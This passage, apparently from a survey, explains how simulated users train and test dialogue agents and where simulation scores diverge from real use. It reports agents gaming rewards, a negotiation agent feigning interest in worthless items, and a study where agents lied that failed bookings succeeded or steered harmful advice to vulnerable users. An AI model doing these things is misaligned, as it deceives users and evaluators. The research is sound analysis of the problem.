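The following dialogue comes from Li, Lipton and colleagues. A person typed the agent's acts. The user wants two tickets for *Deadpool* at 4 pm today in Birmingham, Alabama, and wants to know which cinema is showing it. The published dialogue gives the goal and the acts but not the agenda, so the agenda in the last column is reconstructed from the rules.

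| Agent's act | Simulated user's act | Left on the agenda, top first |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | request(theater; film=Deadpool, time=4 pm) | state, number of people, city, date, ticket |
| inform(theater=Carmike Summit 16) | inform(state=AL) | number of people, city, date, ticket |
| request(number of people) | inform(number of people=2) | city, date, ticket |
| request(city) | inform(city=Birmingham) | date, ticket |
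| request(time) | inform(time=4 pm) | date, ticket |
| request(date) | inform(date=today) | ticket |
| inform(task complete) | thanks() | empty |
| thanks() | (none) | empty, success |

This dialogue takes 14 turns, seven of them by the agent, so the return is 80 − 6 = 74. One of the agent's questions was unnecessary because the user had already mentioned 4 pm in the opening question. The simulator repeated the time without complaint, and the repetition lowered the return by only one point.

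A recognition error would have lowered the return much more. If the error model had changed "2" to "3" and the agent had booked three seats, the dialogue would have failed with a return of −40 − 6 = −46. One wrong digit lowers the return by 120 points, so the agent has a strong reason to confirm details if errors are common.

### What a policy can learn from fixed rules

The most clearly documented regularity in simulated users is their patience. Zhang, Yin and Li (2021), in *Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, point out that a typical simulator answers every request, so an agent gets no clear penalty for asking again about something it already knows. Peng and colleagues give an example in which a poorly trained agent repeatedly asks for the cinema and the time. The simulated user keeps answering until the turn limit, whereas a real user in a similar conversation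 gives up on the ticket.

Zhang, Yin and Li built a simulated user that can get angry. It tracks the intensity of six emotions as numbers, which change after events such as a repeated question, an irrelevant reply or an overlong dialogue. When the negative emotions pass a threshold, the user ends the dialogue with a set probability. With a reward of 80 for success and −40 for failure, a repeated question that carries a 10% risk of the user leaving lowers the expected return by about 12 points, in addition to the usual penalty. The developers still had to decide by hand what makes a user angry and how quickly.

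Policies can also learn the pattern of the simulator's errors. Li, Lipton and colleagues used a simpler version of their simulator to train agents to identify a film from its attributes. The simulated users often gave the wrong critic rating, and all the learned policies tended to ask for it several times. Repeating the question could produce a different answer, as when one simulated user gave 7.5 twice and then 4.0. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, two answers that agree are very likely to be right. Asking again is therefore sensible with this simulator, but a person who misremembers the rating will probably repeat the same wrong number.

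The rules create other regularities, though it is an inference that policies exploit them. The simulated user's constraints are exact and never change, so the agent has no reason to learn to help undecided users or check whether an early answer still holds. If the rules always put items on the agenda in the same order, a policy could learn to wait for a detail instead of asking for it. The simulated user also accepts any cinema or time that doesn't conflict with its goal, so the agent could always offer the first entry in the database and never learn to present a choice.

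The agent can't satisfy the user by inventing a cinema, because the framework's state tracker, which records what the conversation has established, replaces any value that isn't in the database with one that is. Li, Lipton and colleagues considered simulators of this kind a safe way to train agents, but the rules take time to write and have to be rewritten for each new domain.

### A network trained on recorded users

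The main alternative in the 2010s was to learn the user's behaviour from recordings. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator trained on 1,609 dialogues in which real people used a spoken system to find a restaurant. The simulator has the same encoder-decoder structure as the chatbots of the time, but predicts what the user says next.

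A user simulator trained like an ordinary chatbot would be plausible but have no stable goal, so a separate generator supplies one. The generator includes a food type with probability 0.66, an area with probability 0.62 and a price range with probability 0.58, all estimated from the recordings. It then picks the values at random and adds requests, such as one for the phone number. After each agent turn, the program gives the network four lists of zeros and ones that record what the agent did, which requests are still open, which constraints the agent got wrong, and which constraints the user has.

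The lists show that the user wants a certain food but not which one. The network writes a sentence with a placeholder for the food, and the program fills it in. The network can therefore use the same sentence pattern for Spanish and Eritrean food without having seen both in the recordings.

Kreyssig and colleagues had to reconstruct the user's goal at each turn because users sometimes changed it during a dialogue. In one example, the user wants Eritrean food in the south of town, learns that there is none and asks for Spanish food instead. The recordings had labels for the final goal, which would hide this change, and for what the user had said by each turn, which would give away what the user was about to say. The researchers therefore worked backwards from the last turn, copying each constraint to the turn before unless that turn had a different value for the same slot. In the reconstructed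 goals, the user wants cheap Eritrean food in the south from the start, even though the price comes up only at the end, and switches to Spanish food when the agent reports that it can't help.

The simulator also samples its words, because always choosing the most likely sentence would produce the same reply every time a situation recurred. Sampling gives the agent more varied practice than fixed templates do.

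A learned simulator has regularities that nobody chose. Li, Lipton and colleagues warned that agents can easily learn its errors and loopholes and turn false dialogues into "successes". Kreyssig and colleagues suspected a similar problem when longer training made their agents perform worse on a different simulator, but they don't identify the loopholes. One likely source is situations that never occurred in the recorded dialogues, such as the system asking for the area five times in a row. The simulator's network still produces a reply, and if that reply happens to help the agent, training will teach the policy to recreate the situation.

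The agenda-based simulator used for comparison always announced when its goal had changed, so Kreyssig and colleagues made their network generate new sentences until it did the same. A policy trained with either simulator can learn to rely on users saying when they have changed their minds. Real users don't always do this, so the agent could keep searching for the wrong food.

### A world model that learns alongside the agent

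Both of these simulators are finished before the agent starts training. *Deep Dyna-Q* instead keeps updating the simulated user from new dialogues. Peng and colleagues call this learned simulator a world model. It is a small network that takes the current state and the agent's last act and predicts the user's next act, the reward and whether the dialogue ends.

With s for the state and a for the agent's act, the published equations are

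h = tanh(W_h·(s,a) + b_h)

r = W_r·h + b_r

u = softmax(W_u·h + b_u)

t = sigmoid(W_t·h + b_t)

The first line turns the situation into a list of numbers, h, which the other three lines use. The reward r can be any number, u gives a probability for each user act, and t is the probability that the dialogue ends here.

Training starts with an agent and a world model that have both learned from human conversations, then repeats three steps. In the first, the agent talks to a real user, and the program stores every turn and uses a sample of the stored turns to improve the agent by Q-learning. In the second, the world model trains on the same real turns to better predict what the user did. In the third, called planning, the agent holds K simulated dialogues with the world model for each real one and learns from those too.

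The Q-learning update moves the agent's estimate for the act it took towards the target

y = r + γ·max Q′(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and Q′ is an older copy of the estimates that changes only from time to time. The formula is the same for real and simulated turns, but in planning, the world model supplies both the reward and the user act that leads to s′.

An agenda-based simulator uses a rule to compare the booking with the goal, whereas here a network predicts the result during planning. Suppose the agent declares the task complete before answering the user's question about the cinema, and the network wrongly predicts a reward of 80. The target for that act is then 80, and the target for an act leading to it becomes −1 + 0.95·80 = 75 once the estimates have caught up. The error can spread back through the dialogue, and taking the maximum favours acts whose value is overestimated.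 This example is inferred from the equations and is not reported by Peng and colleagues.

Real dialogues can correct the error. When the agent tries the same trick on a person, it gets a reward of −40, and both the agent and the world model learn from the failure. This works only if the agent tries the trick with real users and there is enough real data to outweigh the simulated turns. Peng and colleagues found that poor simulated experience did little harm early in training but was likely to hurt a good agent later, so they reduced K towards the end.

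*Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (2018) keeps the same three outputs. Kwan and colleagues say it adds adversarial training to improve the quality of the simulated experience. In the original method's simulation experiments, the "real user" was the rule-based film-booking simulator, so the world model learned to imitate another program, though a separate trial used people.

### Language models and the database check

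In a role-playing simulator, a general language model writes the customer's messages from a developer's instruction describing the customer and the problem. The simulator needs neither a stack nor a corpus of its own. *τ-bench* (2024) popularised this approach with customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. GPT-4 played the user, following an instruction hidden from the agent, and could see the conversation but not the agent's calls to the company's software.

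The agent can send a message or call a tool that reads or changes the company's database. At the end of the conversation, a program computes

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that the program compares the databases by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each table the agent can change and checking that the hashes match.

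Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle and asks how much the refund will be. If the agent registers the return and gives the amount, it scores 1 × 1 = 1. If it registers the return but never gives the amount, it scores 1 × 0 = 0. If it gives the amount but also returns the toaster from the same order, it scores 0 × 1 = 0, even if the conversation was pleasant.

This is a stricter form of the film-booking test, and it changes the incentives in two ways. First, an agent can get the full reward for correctly refusing a request, which the 2016 simulator would have counted as a failure. If company policy forbids what the customer wants, the right final database is the unchanged one. Second, an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so if the task requires no particular information, it gets the same reward as an agent that correctly refuses.

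The reward also doesn't penalize extra turns. A policy gradient update with the average reward as its baseline gives the same weight to a success after four messages as to one after forty. If all the sampled dialogues fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing. Developers can limit dialogue length instead. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which uses the same kind of database check to train tool-using agents, allows at most 45 agent messages.

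Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that the check can also reject a valid solution that differs from the stored one, and that it does not measure efficiency, trust or whether the customer would use the agent again. Later audits found faults in some of the original tasks and their rewards.

*τ²-Bench* (2025) extends the check to the user's side. In its telephone-support tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the reward depends on whether the customer's mobile data works at the end. The tools also make the simulator more reliable, because a program, rather than the language model, determines what the phone displays. But a capable simulated customer might solve the problem without much help from the agent. *Not Every User Says It All* therefore uses the shop tasks in its experiments,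 where the customer has no tools and can't do the agent's job.

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 language-model user simulators with people and found the simulators too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, and they quietly changed course after an agent's mistake when a person might have objected. The effects on a trained agent described here are inferences from these habits. An agent that always receives the order number in the first message gets no practice in asking for it. An agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" will usually hear yes, but the database check limits what it can gain from easy agreement because a wrong change still scores zero. It might gain more by getting the simulator to recite its instruction. A request to "tell me everything you need today" could produce the whole hidden task in one message, though few real customers could explain their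 needs so completely.

### Models trained to write like users

A fine-tuned simulator also starts from a language model, but its developers train it further on real conversations. They use supervised learning, as they would for a dialogue agent, except that the simulator learns to write the user's messages. Sometimes they add a description of the user's goal to the input. The simulator can learn habits that are hard to get from a prompt, such as writing short messages, leaving out details and making spelling mistakes.

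Zhou and colleagues tested four models specialised for user simulation or human-like behaviour, including UserLM-8B, and none resembled people as closely overall as the best general models. Those general models were mostly much larger, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better. *MIMESIS* (2026) goes further by using learned user simulators as training environments for agents.

A simulator trained on the recordings would probably have the weaknesses of both the corpus-trained network and the role-playing model, though this too is an inference. The recordings cover only replies to the assistants of the time, and most don't include the user's goal. The simulator may write convincing messages but drift from its assigned goal, for instance by accepting an exchange when the task calls for a refund. The database check would then fail the agent for the simulator's mistake. Over many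 dialogues, the policy could learn whatever phrasing keeps the simulator on its task, even if that phrasing doesn't help a person who knows what they want.

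## Results from simulation alone

The easiest way to test a dialogue agent is to have it talk to its training partner, or to a copy of itself, and report the score. A higher score shows that the agent has learned to earn more reward with this partner, but not that people would have better conversations with it. Failures are more informative, since an agent that talks nonsense to a simulator is unlikely to make sense to people.

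The simulated score can differ from what developers want to know for two reasons, the partner and the scoring. Write V(u, r) for an agent's average score when it talks to user u and rule r does the scoring. If all the scores are on the same scale,

V(simulator, reward) − V(people, quality) = [V(simulator, reward) − V(people, reward)] + [V(people, reward) − V(people, quality)]

The left-hand bracket is the sim-to-real gap, where only the conversation partner changes. It grows when the agent learns a simulator exploit, a trick that works on the simulated user but not on people. The right-hand bracket changes only the scoring and grows with reward exploits, which raise the computed score whoever the partner is. A study run only in simulation measures neither bracket, though its transcripts often show which kind of exploit the agent has found.

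### Two copies of a chatbot

Li and colleagues had their 2016 chatbot talk to a copy of itself and compared it with the supervised model and the mutual-information model.

| Measure | Supervised model | Mutual-information model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of simulated conversation (turns) | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct words per word generated | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
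| Distinct bigrams per word generated | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU (overlap with the recorded reply) | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

The lengths are averages over 1,000 opening messages, with every conversation limited to fewer than eight turns. A conversation ended when an agent used one of eight dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same agent shared more than 80% of their words. The reward's terms for ease of answering and new information had penalised almost the same things. The increase from 3.40 to 4.48 turns is therefore mainly evidence that the optimiser increased the reward.

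The test is only partly circular, because the reward used a fixed model's estimate of how likely a dull answer was, while the test checked the words that the trained agents produced. But an agent could lengthen its conversations just by replacing a listed dull phrase with an unlisted one, such as "I have no clue". Li and colleagues acknowledged that the phrase-matching rule produced false positives and false negatives, but found that it worked well in practice.

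The trained agent produced about 41 different bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words, for every 1,000 words. This is an improvement on a model that keeps saying "I don't know", but the measure doesn't distinguish varied replies from nonsense. It is also based on replies to separate messages, so it doesn't measure repetition within a conversation. Li and colleagues gave BLEU little weight because they had not trained the agent to predict the recorded reply.

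### What the judges read

Li and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare the trained agent with the mutual-information model. Three judges assessed each item.

| Comparison | Items | Trained agent preferred | Mutual-information model preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better single reply | 500 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single reply easier to answer | 500 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Better five-turn conversation | 200 | 72% | 12% | 16% |

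The result for single replies was close, and Li and colleagues didn't claim a significant improvement. The result for ease of answering is better evidence for the reward, because people judged that the agent had improved on a property the reward was meant to measure.

The result for whole conversations is the most impressive, but nobody talked to the agent. Judges read transcripts of it talking to itself. Because people judged the conversations instead of the handcrafted reward, the evaluation could expose an agent that had exploited the reward, but the agent's conversation partner was still simulated.

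Pairing each model with a copy of itself probably favoured the trained agent. By the length rule, the older mutual-information model's conversations lasted 3.40 turns on average, so many of its five-turn transcripts must have included a listed dull phrase or a near-repetition. A person would be unlikely to keep answering "See you later" with "See you later". Part of the 72% to 12% margin may therefore reflect how poorly the mutual-information model converses with its own copy, which would matter less with a human partner.

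Training also delayed these breakdowns more than it removed them. In one pair of published conversations, both starting with "How old are you?", the older model says "I don't know what you are talking about" on the fourth turn and the trained agent says it on the fifth.

The trained agent also tended to end its turns with a question. In a random sample of nine replies that Li and colleagues published, four of the trained agent's and one of the older model's end this way. Some of these questions are good conversation, such as "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Others avoid the subject, as when the agent was asked for its full name and replied "What's yours?" The ease-of-answering reward would favour both kinds of question.

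### A loop of three lines

In one published conversation, two agents get stuck in a loop. The first asks "How old are you?", the second replies "Twelve. What's your name?", and the first says "Daniel". The second then asks "How old are you?", and the same three lines repeat with the speakers swapped.

The two agents alternate through a loop of three lines, so neither repeats itself on consecutive turns. An agent that asks about age says "Daniel" on its next turn and "Twelve. What's your name?" on the one after that. These lines have no words in common, so the repetition term does not penalise them. Each line also follows naturally from the one before, so the coherence term does not penalise the loop either.

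Li and colleagues attributed the loop to the policy's two-turn input. A policy that always picks its most likely reply will ask about age again whenever those two turns are "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel". The short training conversations probably contributed too, because a three-line loop can repeat only two of its lines in five turns.

The length test has the same weakness. The loop contains no obviously dull phrase and no overlapping consecutive turns, so it should run until the turn limit and count as one of the longest conversations. A person would probably end the conversation the second time the agent asked their age. The loop continues because the reward doesn't penalize it and the simulated partner never objects. Li and colleagues concede that no handwritten reward covers everything, and both the loop and the agent's drift off topic are consistent with that.

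### Negotiators that stopped sounding human

Success is easier to measure in a negotiation than in small talk. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divided a set of five to seven items made up of books, hats and balls. Each player had private point values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole set, and scored the value of the items they received. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

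The researchers trained a network on 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a second copy as its partner. When they updated both copies, the language diverged from human language. They don't analyse why, but the likely reason is that the reward depended only on the final division of the items, so the messages of two copies changing together had to be intelligible only to each other.

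To remedy this, they kept the partner fixed as the original supervised model, so the learner had to stay intelligible to a network trained on people's messages. They also made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

They then tested the agents with both the fixed partner and people, which allows a direct estimate of the sim-to-real gap. Two of the agents used rollouts, a form of planning. Before each turn, these agents generated ten candidate messages, simulated five ways the negotiation might continue after each, and chose the one with the highest expected score.

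| Agent | Score with simulated partner | Score with people | Difference | Deals agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 67.3% |
| Supervised with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score from 5.4 to 7.1 with the simulated partner but lowered it from 4.7 to 4.3 with people. Lewis and colleagues concluded that their trained agents outperformed the supervised ones in negotiations with people, which is true of the deals that went through. The agent with both reinforcement learning and rollouts averaged 8.0 points per agreed deal, against 6.2 for the supervised model. Across all negotiations, it also outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, but it agreed so few deals that its average was no better than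 the supervised model's 4.7.

In the transcripts, the trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which may explain the difference. This tactic worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. It is a clear simulator exploit, since the scoring rule was the same for both partners. People were somewhat harder to bargain with in any case, as the supervised model's difference of 0.7 shows, but this doesn't explain a difference of 3.7.

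The agents also annoyed people by starting a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counteroffer. In the recorded negotiations, messages that began this way often ended the dialogue. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to expect acceptance after such an opening, regardless of the rest of the message.

Some agents pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so they could later concede it. This worked on people too. In one published dialogue, the agent asks for some books that are worthless to it, gives them up and gets both hats, scoring the full 10 points. Whether this is a reward exploit depends on whether the developers wanted honest bargaining as well as points, since the score measures only points.

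### Higher task scores, worse language

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) repeated the negotiation experiment and found that Lewis and colleagues' remedy didn't always work. Their baseline agent chose its replies word by word and was trained with four reinforcement learning updates for every supervised one. Its average reward rose from 3.75 to 7.61, but the number of different replies it used across all test scenarios fell from 109 to 5.

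The agent had learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball until the simulated user gave in. In one published dialogue, it says "I need the hat and ball" three times. The simulated user objects twice, then agrees, and the agent scores 10. Testing used the same simulator as training, so this trick raised the agent's test scores, and the scores didn't reveal the problem.

Zhao and colleagues' other experiment shows a reward exploit without a simulated user. They used MultiWOZ, a collection of recorded dialogues about trains, restaurants and similar services. The agent rewrote each of the system's turns, while the user's recorded messages stayed the same. A script then scored the dialogue as a success if the agent had made a recommendation and given all the requested information.

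| Agent | Task success | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, word by word | 60.96% | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Same agent after reinforcement learning | 79.07% | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Supervised, whole-reply actions | 57.36% | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Same agent after reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 5.22 | 12.8 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people wrote. A value of 17 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words. The word-level agent came close to the 82.3% success rate of the human replies in the collection, but its replies were no longer normal English. In one example, a traveller gives a day and an arrival time, and the agent responds with a string of placeholders for train numbers, days and a place, joined by a few words such as "leaving" and "on". The placeholder for a train number appears four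 times.

A string like this would satisfy the script for any user. More supervised training improved the word-level agent's language but limited its success rate.

The whole-reply agent mostly avoided this trade-off. For each reply, it chose a code of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values in the negotiation experiment, and a decoder turned the code into a sentence. Reinforcement learning changed only how the agent chose the code. The decoder had been trained on people's replies and stayed fixed, so optimizing the reward couldn't make it write strings of placeholders. Saleh and colleagues' chatbot also made one decision per utterance, but they let the reward change its decoder as well.

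In the negotiation game, the whole-reply agent reached a reward of 7.27, and the number of different replies it used rose from 58 to 202. Its transcripts show several bargaining strategies, such as asking what the other side wants. Given this variety, the agent probably didn't earn its score by exploiting a single loophole, but the score still came from the simulator it had trained with.

### Why a task reward leaves the wording free

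*Language drift* is the gradual loss of normal grammar or meaning when an agent trains on a task reward. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) examined it in a translation game that rewarded agents for successful communication. Training on the reward alone made the agents' word choices flatter and more repetitive. Adding a bonus for text to which a language model assigned high probability made the output more fluent, but it also encouraged very common grammatical words and didn't preserve the meaning, so a fluent sentence could still be a wrong translation.

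Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, copied the agent, trained the copy briefly on the task, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's output. They repeated this process, each time with a new copy. It reduced language drift and improved task completion in a simple signalling game and a translation game.

Language models trained on verifiable rewards, such as a check on the final answer, also drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and define drift as

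LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

where P is the distribution of human language and π is the model. KL divergence measures how badly π predicts text drawn from P. Perplexity is closely related, because its logarithm equals the divergence per word plus a constant that depends only on the human text. Zhao and colleagues' word-level agent therefore drifted by ln(17.11/3.98) = 1.46 per word on MultiWOZ, while the whole-reply agent drifted by ln(5.22/4.05) = 0.25.

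With a reward that checks only the final answer y, the model's expected reward is the average of

π(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) · π(y|x, z)

where z is the reasoning. The sum includes every possible line of reasoning, whether or not a person could read it. The reward therefore doesn't change if the reasoning becomes unreadable, as long as it still leads to the right answer. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training puts no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised training does, because the model has to keep predicting a fixed set of texts. This supports Lewis and colleagues' decision to mix in supervised updates, though the proof doesn't cover a mixture of the two. Sullivan and Koller's experiments also found more drift from reinforcement learning than from supervised training when the original model couldn't already do the task.

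Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. Good results and readable text can still be compatible, because their measure of drift includes changes in how often a model answers correctly. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and a model almost always does. The model's drift grows without limit as its probability of answering wrongly approaches zero, even if everything it writes is clear. It grows slowly, by only 0.23 for each tenfold fall in that probability. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't shown how much drift a useful improvement requires. Zhao and colleagues' whole-reply agent shows that, for at least one task, the damage to language can be much smaller than word-level training suggests.

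### Self-play that carried over to people

Gains from self-play can carry over to games with people. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the negotiation game with GPT-3.5 in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores.

Under the original rules, the model's score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 when it played with a copy of itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 when it played with people. In a cooperative version, where each player received the sum of both players' points, its score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. The human results come from 1,175 dialogues with crowd workers.

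Much of this improvement came from learning to follow the game's rules. The untrained model reached a deal with a copy of itself in only 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or submitted invalid proposals. When Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 300 games between people, self-play raised its score with human partners only from 4.8 to 5.7. The trained models also showed little sign of strategic reasoning.

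Further self-play didn't always help. In the cooperative game, the model's score with people began to fall before the tenth round. After that round, the model reached a deal in 91% of games with a copy of itself but only 64% of games with people, though human mistakes explain part of this difference.

Liao and colleagues also tried a strictly competitive version, in which a player's reward was its own points minus the other player's. The model got better at reaching agreements with a copy of itself but didn't improve against GPT-4. The average self-play score can't show whether the model has improved, because the two copies' rewards always cancel out to zero.

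### A simulated patient and stacked questions

Training with a simulated user could also help prevent reward exploits, because the scorer can take the agent's earlier replies into account. Baldo and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with the counselling model whose replies had come to start with "Okay". DeepSeek 4.1 Flash played the patient. Each training conversation continued a recorded one, with up to four replies from the counsellor. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score was the reward for the whole conversation.

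The counsellor model continued to exploit the reward. As in single-reply training, the reward kept rising while the score on MindEval, the mental-health benchmark, rose and then fell. One recurring fault was stacking questions, or asking two or more separate questions in one turn. In a published example from single-reply training, a client mentions meeting his wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream. The counsellor takes this for the couple's first date, asks what she was like on it, and then asks whether he would rather talk about his family or something else.

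Baldo and colleagues found stacked questions and menus of options both with and without the simulated patient. This points to a reward exploit, since the patient can't have caused a habit that also appears without it. The reward model favoured the habit even though its input included the earlier replies. A patient that answers everything may still have helped the habit persist, but the study doesn't test this.

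The benchmark is itself a simulation. In Baldo and colleagues' version, the language model GLM 5.2 both played the patients and rated the conversations. Ratings by two other models showed the same decline in the single-reply experiment, so that result doesn't depend on one judge. No people took part in these tests, and the ratings can't show how much real clients would mind the extra questions.

### When the simulated user gives the score

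In some experiments, the simulated user also provides the reward. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and found similar problems in both it and Gemma-2 models.

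In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the agent could see. Users tended to give negative ratings when the agent admitted the error. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking. The user's immediate rating rewarded the false claim, although a check on the database would have scored it zero.

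The researchers also simulated therapy conversations in which only some users gave positive ratings to harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A calculation with invented scores shows why such behaviour is hard to notice. Suppose appropriate advice earns 1 point from most users and 0 from the vulnerable 2%, while harmful encouragement earns 0 from most users and 1 from the vulnerable ones. Good advice for everyone averages 0.98, harmful encouragement for everyone averages 0.02, and harmful encouragement for only the vulnerable users averages 1.00. Targeting vulnerable users this way raises the overall average by only 0.02 compared with good advice for everyone, but it raises the score from those users from 0 to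 1. Training therefore strongly rewards a model for treating the two groups differently if it can tell them apart. In the experiment with 2% vulnerable users, the model's results on standard tests of flattery and toxicity didn't change.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but the agent learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

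These cases don't clearly belong to either kind of exploit, because replacing the simulated user with a person would change both the partner and the score. The main question is whether real people share the simulated users' weakness. Real people can't see a failed booking either, so an agent that lied about one could earn a good rating until they discovered the truth. Another set of conversations, about whether to try something harmful such as smoking, depended on simulated users who enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the agent more highly. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

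They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give such ratings, but a simulation can't show how large that minority is. They didn't test the models with real users, because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. As partial support, they cite a study from the same period in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince people that wrong answers were right.

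## Agents tested with a different simulator

Testing an agent with a second simulator costs much less than a trial with people. In a cross-simulator test, developers train an agent on simulator A, then test it with both A and simulator B, which was not used in training. If the agent relies on strategies that work only with A, it should score lower with B.

### How to read a drop

The numbers in this example are invented.

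| Agent trained on | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% |
| B | 88% | 90% |

The success rate of the agent trained with simulator A drops 35 percentage points when simulator B replaces A. The agent trained with B succeeds with B 90% of the time, so the tasks are feasible, and the drop suggests that the other agent depends on A's particular behavior. If the agent trained with B had succeeded only 62% of the time, most of the drop would reflect B being a harder user. It is therefore best to compare agents down a column, where both are tested with the same simulator.

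A small drop in score can also be misleading. *Not Every User Says It All* compares agents trained with "strong" and "weak" simulated users. In one set of *τ²-Bench* experiments, the agents trained with weak users had a smaller drop when the test user changed from strong to weak, but only because they had scored lower with the strong user.

Even an agent that does equally well with both simulators may fail with people. The sim-to-real gap splits into two parts:

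V(A, reward) − V(people, reward) = [V(A, reward) − V(B, reward)] + [V(B, reward) − V(people, reward)]

Testing an agent with a different simulator measures only how much its score changes between the training simulator (A) and the test simulator (B). If both simulators patiently answer any number of questions, asking too many won't lower the agent's score on B, even if many real users would hang up. The scoring rule also stays the same, so the test can miss agents that exploit flaws in the reward.

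The test can also exaggerate a problem. B has habits of its own, and the agent trained on B may reach 90% partly by exploiting them. If so, the 30-point difference between the agents in that column may be much larger than the difference when they talk to people.

### Three simulated travellers

In 2005, researchers normally tested a learned policy on the simulator that had trained it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) instead tried three simulators, which they built from the same 697 recorded dialogues of 97 people using automated systems to book flights, hotels and cars.

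The simplest simulator, the bigram model, chooses a user act according to how often that act followed the system's last act in the recordings. The Levin model allows only sensible pairs of acts, such as a question and its answer, and sometimes adds details the system didn't ask for. The Pietquin model also gives the simulated user a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

The agent had to fill and confirm four flight slots: the two cities, the date and the time. In each turn, for each slot, it could ask for the value, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say London?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning it in passing, or leave the slot out. This gives 4⁴ − 1 = 255 combinations, plus hanging up. The training reward was the usual "20 minus length". For testing, Schatzmann and colleagues used a more gradual score, with 25 points for each slot filled, another 25 for each slot confirmed, and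 the same penalty for length.

The policy trained on the bigram model scored 129.9 when tested with that model, compared with 108.2 for the best handcrafted system in the recordings. The same policy scored only 62.9 with the Pietquin model. All three policies, including those trained on the two better models, scored similarly well with the bigram model, so it was too easy a test to show which policy was bad.

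The failure occurred because the bigram model kept replying to implicit confirmations that came without a question. In many states, the policy trained on it only confirmed a slot implicitly and asked nothing. Users in the recordings had often spoken after turns that contained an implicit confirmation, but these turns could also contain a question, so the bigram model couldn't learn that an implicit confirmation alone may get no answer. The Pietquin model usually stayed silent after such a confirmation, and the agent could spend several turns waiting for a response.

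The cross-simulator test missed another exploit because all three simulators shared the same weakness. Every learned policy opened by asking for all four slots at once. On average, the policies requested more than 90% of the unknown slots in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the handcrafted systems. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real users to answer such questions badly or hang up, but none of the simulators modelled this behaviour.

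Schatzmann and colleagues had no human trial, so they checked the policies against the recordings. For each of 643 dialogues, they measured how highly the learned policy ranked the acts the recorded system had chosen, and then whether dialogues closer to the policy had scored better. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. This matches the cross-simulator results, but the correlations are low. They dismissed the bigram policy's correlation as not significant because it was below 0.195, which is roughly the threshold for 100 dialogues. For 643 independent dialogues the threshold would be about 0.08, so the correlation would be significant even for the bigram policy, which has the known exploit.

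### Rules against a network

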